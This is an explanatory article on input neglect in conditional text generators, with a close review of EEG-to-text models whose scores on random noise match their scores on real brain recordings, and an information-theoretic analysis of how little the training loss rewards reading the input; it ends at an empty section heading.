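# Shortcut learning in conditional text generators: when a pretrained decoder ignores its input

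## What does it mean for a text generator to ignore its input?

Conditional text generators write text in response to an input. They might caption a photograph, transcribe a recording, translate a French sentence into English, or produce the words somebody was reading while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Developers train them on inputs paired with the text that belongs with each one, called its *label*. (Elsewhere in machine learning a label is often a category such as "cat", but here it is usually a whole sentence.) *Input neglect* is the failure in which the input makes little or no difference to the output. If one photograph is swapped for another, the model is still about as likely to write any given caption. The text can still be fluent and close to what a person would have written, so the failure is easy to overlook. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues,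 2024) found that models built to turn scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) into sentences scored about the same on random numbers as on real recordings.

Suppose a developer trains a captioner only on street photographs of one small town, where nearly all the buses are red. The captions often mention the high street, the market square and the red buses. The model could write "A red bus waits outside the town hall" for every picture and be right fairly often.

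### How the text comes out

A typical generator has an *encoder*, which turns the input into lists of numbers (vectors), and a *decoder*, which writes the text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each new token, T5's decoder draws on the encoder's output and the tokens already written, but only the encoder's output comes directly from the input. Many newer systems merge the encoder and decoder into a single stack that takes the input and the earlier tokens as one sequence, and each prediction can still use both.

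Write $x$ for the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the text. The probability of the whole text is then a product of one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Wang and Ji (2022), in *Open Vocabulary Electroencephalography-To-Text Decoding and Zero-shot Sentiment Classification*, used this factorisation with EEG features in the place of $x$; for the town captioner $x$ is a photograph. The equation is only the chain rule of probability, and nothing in it obliges a factor to vary with $x$. A decoder that computes each token from the earlier tokens alone satisfies it perfectly well.

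Training adjusts the model to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the captioner gives "bus" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 2.3 bits to the loss. If it gives "hall" a probability of 0.9 after "outside the town", that token adds 0.15 bits. The second loss can be this small even if the captioner ignores the photograph, because the preceding words already make "hall" very likely.

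Under *teacher forcing*, the standard way to train a decoder, the model predicts each token from the label's previous tokens, even where it would have written something else. In *free-running generation*, the decoder has only the input and what it has written so far, as when it captions a photograph that nobody has described. Raffel and colleagues train T5 with teacher forcing and use free-running generation at test time. Some researchers also use teacher forcing at test time, which Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, call "appropriate for training but inappropriate for evaluation".

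To score the output, researchers mostly compare it with a reference text, usually the label. BLEU, devised for translation (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes output that is too short. The measures in *ROUGE* (2004) count similar overlaps for summaries but emphasize how much of the reference the output recovers. Word error rate is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference, so it can exceed 100%. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines retrieval accuracy as how often an output, once the texts are converted into vectors, lies closer to its own reference than to any of $N-1$ others drawn at random, where chance is $1/N$.

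### What the decoder already knows

A *pretrained* decoder has learned language before training on the paired data. Two pretrained models, BART and T5, recur in this literature, and both were trained to repair damaged text. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained BART by masking 30% of the tokens in a document, shuffling its sentences and having the model reproduce the original. T5's task is narrower because the model writes out only the missing words. Raffel and colleagues, for example, remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", put a marker in each gap, and train the model to output the removed words with markers between them.

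This training teaches both models much grammar and many facts, but they learn somewhat different skills. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 with no other training has never had to produce natural text, since each of its targets began with a marker. BART, by contrast, has written whole documents. Lewis and colleagues add that if the damage destroyed all information about the source, BART would be a language model with no input. In practice, the damage is only partial for both models, and their training rewards close reading of the damaged text, which contains most of the answer. However, the models learn to read only text, so photographs and brain recordings are unfamiliar inputs.

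Pretraining is most attractive when paired training examples are scarce. On the SQuAD question-answering test, T5 gave exactly the right answer 80.88% of the time with pretraining and 50.31% without. On English-to-French translation, which has a very large training set, its BLEU score was 39.82 with pretraining and 39.77 without. Wang and Ji, whose largest training set held 10,710 samples, chose BART for this reason. They placed a new, randomly initialised encoder in front of it, as Lewis and colleagues had done for translation from Romanian. When training on the pairs begins, the decoder can already write English, but the new encoder's output carries no meaning for it yet.

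The *label prior*, $p(y)$, is the distribution of target texts when the input is unknown, and it is all the decoder can learn from the labels alone. In the town example, it includes the red buses, the market square and the usual length and tone of a caption. When a question comes with the picture, the relevant prior is $p(y \mid \text{question})$, which puts most of its probability on "red" for "What colour is the bus?"

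### Shortcuts

Writing from the label prior is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes can appear in the other corners, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

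Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training set, such as calling anything with a white pixel a star. Some work only on the training set, which is overfitting. Others also work on the usual test set, which researchers make by setting aside a random part of the same data. In the toy example of telling stars from moons, at least three rules pass this test: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). Only shape is the *intended* rule, which still works when position and size change. The other two are shortcuts. Researchers can't distinguish them from the intended rule by scores on the usual test set, or work out from the data which rule someone intended.

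The same categories apply to the town captioner. A model that has memorized every training photograph with its caption, and writes nonsense for a new one, fits only the training set. A model that writes likely captions for the town, regardless of the picture, may well pass a test on new photographs of the same streets. It fails on photographs of another town, and it also fails on photographs of the original town if the test checks whether each caption matches its picture.

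Unlike a fully input-blind captioner, the star-and-moon network did use the picture, though it relied on the wrong aspect of it. In a two-way classification with equal classes, a rule that ignores the input gets only half the answers right, so its failure is obvious. But a caption earns partial credit for sharing "a", "street" and "red bus" with the reference, so a captioner that ignores the picture can still get a respectable score. Whether input neglect counts as a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues therefore depends on the scoring as well as on the data.

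A language model can write nearly all of a caption once it is given the nouns. In *Generating captions without looking beyond objects*, Heuer, Monz and Smeulders (2016) trained a translation model on 500,000 pairs to turn a caption's nouns, in random order, into the full caption, so that "plate food table woman" became "A woman sitting at a table eating a plate of food". At test time they gave it the nouns from captions that an ordinary image captioner had written. The share of its word sequences that matched the references was at most 3.2 percentage points below the ordinary captioner's. Geirhos and colleagues cite this experiment when they remark that a network can caption an image plausibly without ever looking at it. The experiment shows something a little weaker, because the translation model never saw an image but got its nouns from a system that had.

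### Total and partial neglect

That leaves room for degrees of neglect. Here are three versions of the town captioner on three photographs:

| Photograph | Total neglect | Partial neglect | Correct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty green bus at the station | People walk past shops on the high street. | A red bus waits outside the town hall. | An empty green bus stands at the station. |
| A dog asleep on the bakery steps | People walk past shops on the high street. | A man walks his dog past the church. | A dog sleeps on the bakery steps. |
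| Market stalls in the rain | People walk past shops on the high street. | Shoppers crowd the market on a sunny morning. | Rain falls on the market stalls. |

Neglect is *total* when the model gives each text the same probability whatever the input, so that $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x')$ for every text $y$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$. If the decoder always takes the most probable token, every picture gets the same caption. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probability, the captions will vary and some will fit their picture by chance, so varied captions don't prove that the model uses the picture. The fixed distribution doesn't have to match the label prior, because a badly trained model can ignore the picture and also misjudge how common each caption is.

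In *partial* neglect, only some of the factors in the product that should depend on the input do. The output may get the topic right but invent details, as when a captioner takes "bus" from the picture and "red" from the prior. This is harder to catch than the same caption for every image, since a reader who spot-checks the output will find buses where there are buses. According to *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (2018), the predictions of image captioners from before the present generation of models depended less and less on the image as the caption went on, with peaks at the nouns. Some of that decline is harmless, since even a good captioner would need little from the image to predict "food" after "a plate of". It becomes neglect when the image could have corrected a word but did not.

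### Neighbouring failures, and one thing that is not a failure

*Verbatim memorisation* means copying out training texts. A model can do this while making full use of its input. A captioner that identifies the bakery in a photograph and reproduces a training caption about it depends entirely on the photograph. A model can also neglect its input without ever repeating a training sentence. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) reports two percentages that help distinguish copying from neglect: the share of captions that occur only once in the model's output and the share that do not occur in the training set. Copying lowers the share of captions not found in the training set. If a decoder ignores its input completely and always takes the most probable token, it produces the same caption every time, so the share that occur only once falls to zero. The word "memorising" is ambiguous here, because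 Jo and colleagues also use it for learning the general patterns of the labels, which is closer to learning the label prior.

*Hallucination* is the broader term for text that the input does not support, and neglect is one of its causes. A captioner may also report a pedestrian because its encoder misidentified a lamp post as a person. This is a misreading rather than neglect, because a different photograph would have produced a different caption. Neglect does not always produce a false statement. The caption "A street in a small town" is true of almost every picture in the collection but does not distinguish between them.

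Proper use of a prior is harder to distinguish from neglect. Suppose 90% of a town's buses are red and 10% are green. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a colour given the picture is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability that a bus of that colour would look like this. For a clear photograph of a green bus, let the likelihood be 0.95 for green and 0.01 for red. The probability of green is then 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009), or about 91%, so a captioner should write "green" despite the prior. At dusk the bus is a greyish smear, and the likelihoods might be 0.5 for green and 0.4 for red. The probability of green is then 12%, so the captioner should write "red" even if the bus was in fact green. A captioner that neglects the picture also writes "red" at dusk, so only the clear photograph distinguishes the two. People also rely on expectation. Geirhos and colleagues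 note that people react faster to objects in familiar surroundings, but that missing context affects their judgements much less than it affects a network's.

At the far end of this scale the picture is equally probable under every answer. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) works through that case for questions about images. If the model's internal representation $z$ of the image is independent of the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known, then $P(z \mid A, Q) = P(z \mid Q)$, the two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and

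$$P(A \mid z, Q) = P(A \mid Q).$$

When $z$ carries no information about the answer, the answer distribution is exactly the prior, and the decoder has made no mistake. The information was lost earlier, in the encoder or perhaps in the camera. The model's outputs look the same as those of a model whose decoder ignores a good representation, but the two problems need different repairs.

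## What happened when EEG-to-text models were given random noise?

Recording EEG needs no surgery, so a program that turned it into sentences could help people who have lost the ability to speak. Before 2022, the most accurate systems for decoding language from the brain mostly relied on electrodes inside the skull, and they chose among a few hundred words at most. In 2022, Wang and Ji tried to decode language from scalp recordings using BART's full vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. They reported a score of 40.1 on BLEU-1, which counts shared single words but not longer sequences. Two years later, Jo and colleagues tested the system on random numbers.

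### Wang and Ji's system

The recordings come from ZuCo, a public dataset of EEG and eye-tracking data from volunteers who read sentences on a screen at their own pace. Wang and Ji used data from 12 readers in its first release and 18 in its second. The sentences come from film reviews and Wikipedia passages, and many of the Wikipedia passages are biographical. Volunteers read some of the Wikipedia passages with a question in mind, such as whether the sentence mentioned a nationality.

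The eye tracker links each stretch of EEG to the word the reader was looking at. For each of these words, the model receives 840 numbers giving the average signal strength in eight frequency bands across the scalp. Wang and Ji treat the resulting sequence like a sentence in a foreign language. Their new six-layer encoder turns it into vectors that BART can take in place of its own word vectors. They trained the encoder and BART together.

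The data were split by sentence, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, so no test sentence appeared in training. The model therefore couldn't reproduce a memorised answer, but it could still learn the label prior, meaning what film reviews and short biographies usually sound like. It also had few labels to learn from, because the 10,710 recordings in the largest training set cover only about 840 different sentences, each read by a dozen or so people.

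Wang and Ji's scores rose as they added data. With half of the film-review readers, BLEU-1 was 33.5. Adding the other half, who had read the same reviews, brought it to 34.5, while adding Wikipedia recordings from the original half brought it to 37.3. Wang and Ji put the larger gain down to more diverse sources. A decoder that learned only from the labels would show the same pattern, since extra readers add no new sentences and Wikipedia adds hundreds. (The test sentences seem to have changed along with the training data, which makes the comparison hard to interpret in any case.)

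They also pointed out that the model produced "Puerto Rico" and "George W. Bush" in the right places, and that it wrote "bad" where a reviewer had written "monsterous", which they counted as a semantic match. They did not test the model on an input that contained no information.

### Noise in place of the recordings

Jo and colleagues reran the system with BART and then with two other pretrained models in its place, T5 and Pegasus, which its developers built for summarising. They replaced the EEG features with random numbers from a normal distribution during training, during testing, during both or during neither. They then scored each model's output on the test sentences in two ways: with teacher forcing, which raises scores by giving away the preceding words, and free-running. Wang and Ji's code had used teacher forcing. These are the BLEU-1 scores for models trained on the first release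 of ZuCo:

| Trained on | Tested on | BART, free-running | Pegasus, free-running | T5, free-running | BART, teacher forcing | Pegasus, teacher forcing | T5, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 8.47 | 16.64 | 39.31 | 38.18 | 43.50 |
| EEG | noise | 13.87 | 8.58 | 15.42 | 39.34 | 38.30 | 43.53 |
| noise | EEG | 14.05 | 9.12 | 15.95 | 39.67 | 39.10 | 43.47 |
| noise | noise | 14.22 | 9.06 | 15.54 | 39.69 | 39.17 | 43.63 |

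BART did slightly better on noise than on EEG, with or without teacher forcing. The text it generated without teacher forcing was also poor, with a word error rate of 108%.

Teacher forcing affected scores far more than the choice between EEG and noise. Jo and colleagues call the effect "at least a three-fold increase", but this overstates the BLEU-1 gains. T5's score rose from 16.64 to 43.50, a factor of 2.6, and BART's rose by a factor of 2.9. Of the three models in the table, only Pegasus more than tripled its score. The claim holds for BLEU-2 and above, where BART went from 2.97 to 22.09.

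The sample outputs are easier to interpret than the scores. They show that free-running BART had learned that ZuCo sentences are often about a man's career, whether it was trained and tested on EEG or on noise. For a review that called a film not particularly good, but not monstrous either, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." For a review that complained of a formulaic crime drama, it produced "He was a member of the Democratic National Committee". The noise version also began with "He was" and placed its subjects at the University of Virginia and Trinity College, Cambridge.

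With teacher forcing, the EEG and noise versions gave the same output for the first review, "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." Wang and Ji had counted the "bad" as a decoded meaning, but it also appears when the model has never received any EEG.

Even so, the free-running outputs did vary from one input to the next. Jo and colleagues generated them with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step and involves no chance, so the different biographies must come from differences in the input. By the strict definition, this is not total neglect. But the noise-trained model's text also varied, even though its inputs had nothing to do with the sentences. The input affected which biography came out, but only arbitrarily. The BART system that Wang and colleagues retrained in 2026 was a more extreme case, producing the same sentence for every input and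 scoring identically on EEG and noise.

### What the four combinations rule out

Earlier papers had reported only the score for models trained and tested on EEG. That score alone can't show whether a model uses the EEG, because a model that ignores it and relies on the distribution of the target texts could reach the same score.

Testing an EEG-trained model on noise shows whether its score depends on the recordings. BART trained on EEG scored 13.69 on real recordings and 13.87 on noise, so its score did not depend on the content of the test recordings. The EEG might still have helped indirectly during training. A model trained and tested on noise cannot get this help, because it has only its pretraining and the labels. That model scored 14.22, a prior-only baseline that the EEG-trained model did not beat.

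Training a model on noise and then testing it on EEG is a useful control because the model has had no chance to learn what EEG means. Real EEG and random numbers differ in scale and regularity, so a network may produce slightly better text for one of them without decoding anything. If a noise-trained model also scores higher on EEG than on noise, the same gap in an EEG-trained model is not evidence of decoding.

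This matters for T5, where the result is less clear than for BART. The EEG-trained T5 scored 1.22 points higher on EEG than on noise. The noise-trained T5 also scored higher on EEG, by 0.41 points, so perhaps a third of the gap doesn't come from learning to read EEG. On a second training set, which replaced the question-guided reading with recordings from ZuCo's second release, the EEG-trained T5 scored 16.76 on EEG and 15.70 on noise, while the noise-trained T5 scored 15.86 on EEG and 16.26 on noise. Training and testing on EEG therefore gave the highest score both times. Jo and colleagues do not discuss this, and they report only one run per combination, on little more than a hundred different test sentences, so a lead of about one point could easily be luck. Still, the free-running scores for T5 don't justify concluding that the EEG contributed nothing.

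Under teacher forcing, the results on the first training set don't have this ambiguity, since T5's four scores differ by at most 0.16 points. These scores had made EEG-to-text look promising, but the EEG contributed essentially nothing to them.

A second result from Wang and Ji is also in doubt. They passed their decoded film reviews to a text classifier, which identified whether the review each person had read was positive, neutral or negative with 55.3% accuracy. Classifiers trained directly on the EEG were between 30.9% and 36.6% accurate, about the same as guessing. The decoded text probably came from the same teacher-forced procedure, which would mean the decoder was given the true review while generating the text. Jo and colleagues did not rerun this test.

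### The reaction

Wang and Ji accepted the criticism. In the notes to their code, *EEG To Text*, they now describe an unintentional bug in the evaluation, thank Jo, Yang and their colleagues for finding it, and direct readers to the corrected version. Wang and Ji also archived the original code.

*Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025) made the same comparison and found that many EEG-to-text models do as well on noise as on EEG, or better. Zhang and colleagues then extended the comparison to eight models: Wang and Ji's system, two other EEG-to-text systems (BELT and DeWave), Pegasus, T5, two networks designed to extract features from EEG, and EEGPT, a large model pretrained on EEG. In the noise condition, they trained and tested the models on random input. In free-running BLEU-1 on ZuCo, four models scored higher on EEG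 and four on noise, and the largest gap was 1.24 points.

This is weaker confirmation for BART, Pegasus and T5 than for the other five models. All six of their free-running BLEU-1 scores are within 0.1 of those in Jo and colleagues' table, so they look like reruns of the same code on the same data, although Zhang and colleagues say they used both releases of ZuCo and that table covers only the first. Zhang and colleagues also call the EEG and noise scores statistically indistinguishable without naming a test, and one of their measures is mild evidence of a difference. On ZuCo, the correlation between a vector computed from the EEG and a vector computed from the true sentence was higher for EEG than for noise in all eight models, though never by as much as one percentage point. The models share the same data, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

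Some researchers still give the decoder part of the answer. *EEGHyena2* (2026) compares ZuCo decoders under a "known-first-word protocol", in which the decoder starts from the true first word of the sentence. This helps the decoder much less than full teacher forcing, but in a collection of film reviews and biographies, a first word such as "He" narrows down the rest considerably.

### Were the data at fault?

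Zhang and colleagues accept that models trained on ZuCo don't use the EEG, but they attribute this to the dataset. EEG drifts with attention, fatigue and small shifts of the electrodes, so the same thought can produce a different signal a day later. In ZuCo, no one reads the same sentence again in a later session, so a model has little basis for separating the sentence's effect on the signal from changes between days.

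COFETT is a new corpus in which people repeat sentences many times. In each trial, a participant reads a short Chinese sentence word by word, such as "Today's dinner tasted great", and then silently recalls it. Only the recall is used as data. Over the first four days, each participant read and recalled 1,124 sentences once a day. Over the next four, they did the same with a different set of 252 sentences four times a day, so each of these has 16 recordings per participant.

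Zhang and colleagues also trained their models to predict, from EEG, the vector that LaBSE, a multilingual language model, assigns to the sentence. They scored each model by the Pearson correlation between the predicted vector and LaBSE's, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% means no linear relation. This score doesn't depend on a decoder's text, so fluent writing can't hide a failure to use the input. On COFETT, Wang and Ji's system scored 14.92% with EEG and 5.96% with noise. EEGPT did best, with 17.13% for EEG and 6.51% for noise. On ZuCo, Wang and Ji's system scored 5.98% with EEG.

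The noise control seems not to have been rerun for COFETT. Otherwise, these figures would be good evidence. BART scores 5.96% on noise for both COFETT and ZuCo, and the other seven models' noise scores also match to the second decimal. Zhang and colleagues report seven measures per model in a further table for COFETT, and all 56 noise scores equal the ZuCo ones, including a word error rate of 111.10% for BART. One corpus is English and the other Chinese, so separate runs could not plausibly produce identical scores. The paper describes noise runs only for ZuCo, although it also says that performance on COFETT "collapses under the same noise controls".

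A noise control run on COFETT itself might well have scored higher than 5.96%. A model that ignores the EEG can learn to output the average vector of its training sentences, which will correlate somewhat with any test sentence on a similar subject. The 252 sentences of the last four days come from only two topic categories, so they may resemble one another more than ZuCo's reviews and biographies do. Finding out how much of the 14.92% this explains would require training on noise again.

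The test of repetition has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues removed the repeats and added new sentences to keep the amount of EEG constant, and Wang and Ji's system fell from 14.92% to 6.03%. But in that condition, all eight models have free-running BLEU-1 scores within 0.02 of their EEG scores on ZuCo. The two sets of recordings come from different people and different languages, so the agreement is hard to explain unless the scores for that condition also come from ZuCo. If so, the test compares two corpora and doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

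The improvement barely appears in word-overlap scores. On COFETT, with repetitions, BART's BLEU-1 was 14.36 for EEG and a reported 14.18 for noise. Zhang and colleagues blame BLEU, because text can score well on it just by containing words the language model tends to produce anyway. They may be right, but the COFETT results do not yet show that a model can write the correct sentence from EEG.

### Recognising a sentence or decoding a new one

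COFETT may also be an easier test than ZuCo. Wang and Ji tested on sentences that were absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues divide COFETT by session, and participants read the same sentences in different sessions, so a test sentence can also appear in training. In one experiment, the test set holds the fifteenth and sixteenth recordings of every sentence, and the training set holds earlier recordings of some or all of those sentences. More sentences and more repetitions both improved the score, but once every test sentence was represented in training, adding sentences from the first four days did not improve it further. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training and test data must come from the same semantic domain. An equally good explanation is that the model learns to recognise particular sentences and learns little that transfers to others.

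In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish candidate identification, exact transcription and reconstruction of meaning, and argue that each needs its own test. By their distinction, COFETT's results so far show something close to candidate identification. This would still be useful to a person who needed to choose among 252 prepared sentences, but it is not open-vocabulary decoding.

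A model could also recognize sentences from cues other than language. The recall phase lasts 0.4 seconds for each character plus another 0.4 seconds, so a model could infer a sentence's length from the recording's duration unless it receives segments cut to a common length. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they changed the order of the sentences between sessions. If the order was fixed, a model could estimate how far the participant had got in the list from the signal's drift over a session.

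For their most direct argument that EEG contains language, they compared pairs of recordings without using a text generator. They tested whether two recordings of the same sentence resemble each other more than two recordings of different sentences, using two measures of similarity. Correlated components analysis finds the combinations of electrodes whose signals agree best across two recordings, and a higher value means the recordings are more similar. MINDFUL measures how much the statistical distributions of the two signals differ, so a lower value means they are more similar.

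| Recordings compared | Correlation, same sentence | Correlation, different sentences | MINDFUL, same sentence | MINDFUL, different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, close in time | 21.74% | 21.48% | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| Same person, different days | 18.27% | 17.70% | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| Different people | 14.29% | 14.76% | 1.96 | 2.07 |

Within one person, repeating the sentence raised the correlation by 0.26 or 0.57 percentage points, while recording close together in time raised it by more than three. Between people, repeating the sentence lowered the correlation. On the MINDFUL measure, recordings of the same sentence were more alike in all three rows of the table, most clearly when they were made close together in time. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, and recordings of the same sentence share its length, so timing could account for part of the resemblance. They call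 the language component comparatively weak but take the results as evidence that decoding is feasible. The table is consistent with that conclusion, but also with there being no usable language signal.

Zhang and colleagues had only two participants, whom they chose from seven volunteers for their scores on an attention test after five days of meditation training. Even a clean result would therefore not show how well the method works for most people. They estimate by extrapolation that each sentence would need some 700 repetitions to bring EEG about as close to text as two languages are to each other.

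### What remains open about EEG

The noise experiments show that the reported scores of several well-known models did not come from brain activity, but they can't show that the brain activity held no information about the text. That information may be absent from scalp recordings, or it may be lost when researchers reduce the recording for each word to 840 averages. It may also survive in those averages but be too faint for a model to learn from 840 sentences. In each case, a decoder pretrained on English would score similarly on EEG and on noise.

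Later ZuCo models do beat chance without teacher forcing. Wang and colleagues report that their model, SemKey, has a retrieval accuracy of 72.29% against one other text and 16.24% against 23 others, where chance is 4.17%. An earlier model, GLIM, reached 66.83% and 10.74%. If half the sentences were film reviews and half were factual statements, a model that could only tell the two types apart, and picked at random among texts of the right type, would succeed 75% of the time against one other text and 8.3% of the time against 23. The easier test therefore proves very little, but SemKey's result on the harder one requires information beyond the type of text.

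That information could come from labels rather than the language in the EEG, because the encoders of both models also receive labels for the reader and the dataset. All the film reviews are in ZuCo's first release, so a label that identifies the second release also identifies the sentence as factual. When Wang and colleagues replaced the EEG with noise only at testing, SemKey's text became gibberish, but this result does not show what the model had learned to use. Training a version on noise with the same labels would show how well the model can do with the labels alone.

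*Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* describes a model for the smaller task of decoding single words, which the team tested on 723 people who were reading or listening. Some wore EEG caps, and others underwent magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. With that many people, a small effect like the one T5 may have shown on ZuCo would be much easier to distinguish from chance.

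## How much does the training loss reward reading the input?

Training on thousands of real recordings lowered the loss of Wang and Ji's system, yet the system later scored just as well when given random numbers instead. A model can lower its loss substantially by learning only the label prior. Information theory gives the exact amount by which reading the input could lower the loss further, and on some datasets that amount is tiny.

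### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely words has 3 bits. Lopsided choices have less. If 90% of a town's buses are red and 10% are green, the colour of a random bus has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because "red" is usually right. The general formula is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

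*Conditional entropy*, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$. *Mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is the average number of bits that $X$ provides about $Y$. It is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and for discrete quantities it can't exceed the entropy of $X$ or of $Y$. A clear photograph of a bus provides 0.47 bits about its colour.

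### The gap between reading and ignoring

Take one photograph $x$, with $p(y \mid x)$ as the true distribution of its captions, and a model that gives each caption the probability $r(y)$. The model's average loss on that photograph is

$$H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,r\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the number of extra bits that result from using $r$ instead of $p(\cdot \mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A model that reads the photograph can match $r$ to $p(\cdot \mid x)$ for each one, which removes this term and leaves an average loss of $H(Y \mid X)$, the lowest possible.

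A model that ignores the photograph has to use the same $r$ for all of them, so its average loss depends only on how common each caption is overall. Its best choice is the label prior, $r(y) = p(y)$, which gives a loss of $H(Y)$. The difference between the two best models is therefore

$$H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = I(X;Y).$$

The loss rewards reading the input by exactly the number of bits that the input provides about the text.

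This result assumes unlimited data. In a finite training set no two recordings are identical, so a large network can memorise which recording goes with which sentence. If ZuCo's roughly 840 training sentences were equally common, identifying the right one would reduce the training loss by $\log_2 840$, or about 9.7 bits per sentence. A network could achieve this reduction even with random numbers as input, provided each sentence kept the same numbers throughout training, but what it memorised would not help with a new sentence.

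To estimate the real gap, researchers can train one model with the input and another without it, then take the difference between their losses on new data. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020) calls this difference cross-mutual information and uses it to measure how much a source sentence helps to predict its translation. Each loss can only overestimate the corresponding entropy, so the difference may be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, recommend the same kind of estimate because the sample size limits any guaranteed lower bound. They prove that a 99%-confidence lower bound that holds for every distribution will almost never exceed $2\ln N + 5$ nats on $N$ independent samples (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 10,710 samples, the size of Wang and Ji's largest training set, that is about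 34 bits. This limit rules out certifying a gap of hundreds of bits, though not detecting a gap of a few bits.

### One bit in sixty

Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, and the best model without the input has an average loss of 3 bits per token, or 60 bits per sentence. If the input reveals only which of two equally likely topics the sentence has, reading it lowers the loss by 1 bit, to 59. That is 0.05 bits per token, a reduction of less than 2%, which a developer would hardly notice on a plot of the training loss.

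Telling a film review from a biography saves at most 1 bit, which may be all the developer wanted from the input. The loss gives that bit no more weight than a bit saved on commas or on the choice between "film" and "movie". A 2% improvement in general language modelling saves 1.2 bits, which is more than perfect use of the input would save.

Reading the input reduces the loss by a much larger proportion when the input determines most of the wording. If a French source sentence reduced the loss on its 20-token English translation from 3 bits per token to 1, ignoring the source would raise the total loss from 20 bits to 60. A translation model would therefore do poorly if it ignored the source entirely, although it could still ignore the source for a few words with little increase in loss.

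### When the model also receives a question

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for models that take an image $V$ and a question $Q$ and produce an answer $A$. The paper defines a model's *grounding* as the average KL divergence between its answer distributions for two images drawn independently for the same question. Grounding is zero exactly when the image has no effect on the answer distribution, which is total neglect. By Proposition 1, the lowest possible loss is $H(A \mid Q)$ for a model with zero grounding and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ for any model. The difference is the *conditional mutual information*, $I(A;V \mid Q)$, which is the number of bits the image adds about the answer once the question is known. A clear photograph adds 0.47 bits for "What colour is the bus?" but none for "What colour is the green bus?"

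The proof assumes that the models can represent any distribution of answers. It shows that a model that ignores the image can come within $I(A;V \mid Q)$ of the minimum loss. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss "cannot identify grounding", which is too strong if this gap is above zero, because the lowest loss then belongs to a model that uses the image, and perfect training would find it. They are more careful in an appendix, where they note that the proposition does not show that training will select a model that ignores the image.

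Ahmed and colleagues also had five large models answer 4,751 benchmark questions with and without the images. The average gain in accuracy from the image ranged from 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, to 77.3 on DocVQA, which asks about documents. They point out that these gains do not estimate the gap. An image might hold the answer to a difficult medical question even if none of the five models can read it.

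The gap can also be small because the rest of the input already gives away the part in question. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, study robots that choose an action $a$ from a camera image $v$ and a written instruction $\ell$. Here the input at risk of neglect is the instruction, and its value has an upper limit:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

In typical robot training data, one instruction covers every frame of a demonstration, and a view of a drawer nearly always comes with an instruction to open or close it. The instruction is easy to guess from the image, so a model that ignores the instruction has only a slightly higher loss. *LangForce* (2026) calls this "information collapse". SemKey could have the same problem, because the EEG adds no information about anything the model can already infer from its dataset label.

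*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the robot model π0.5 depended less on its instruction when the scene made the task clearer, which fits this account. With an empty instruction, the model's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks that the scene made fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene was ambiguous. Even the smaller fall suggests that the model did not ignore the instruction entirely, though some of that fall may have occurred because an empty instruction is unusual. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the late layers of each model that accepts instructions. It identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy even though the robots' behaviour mostly stayed the same, which suggests that information can reach a network's late layers and have little effect on its output.

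### Which words the input helps with

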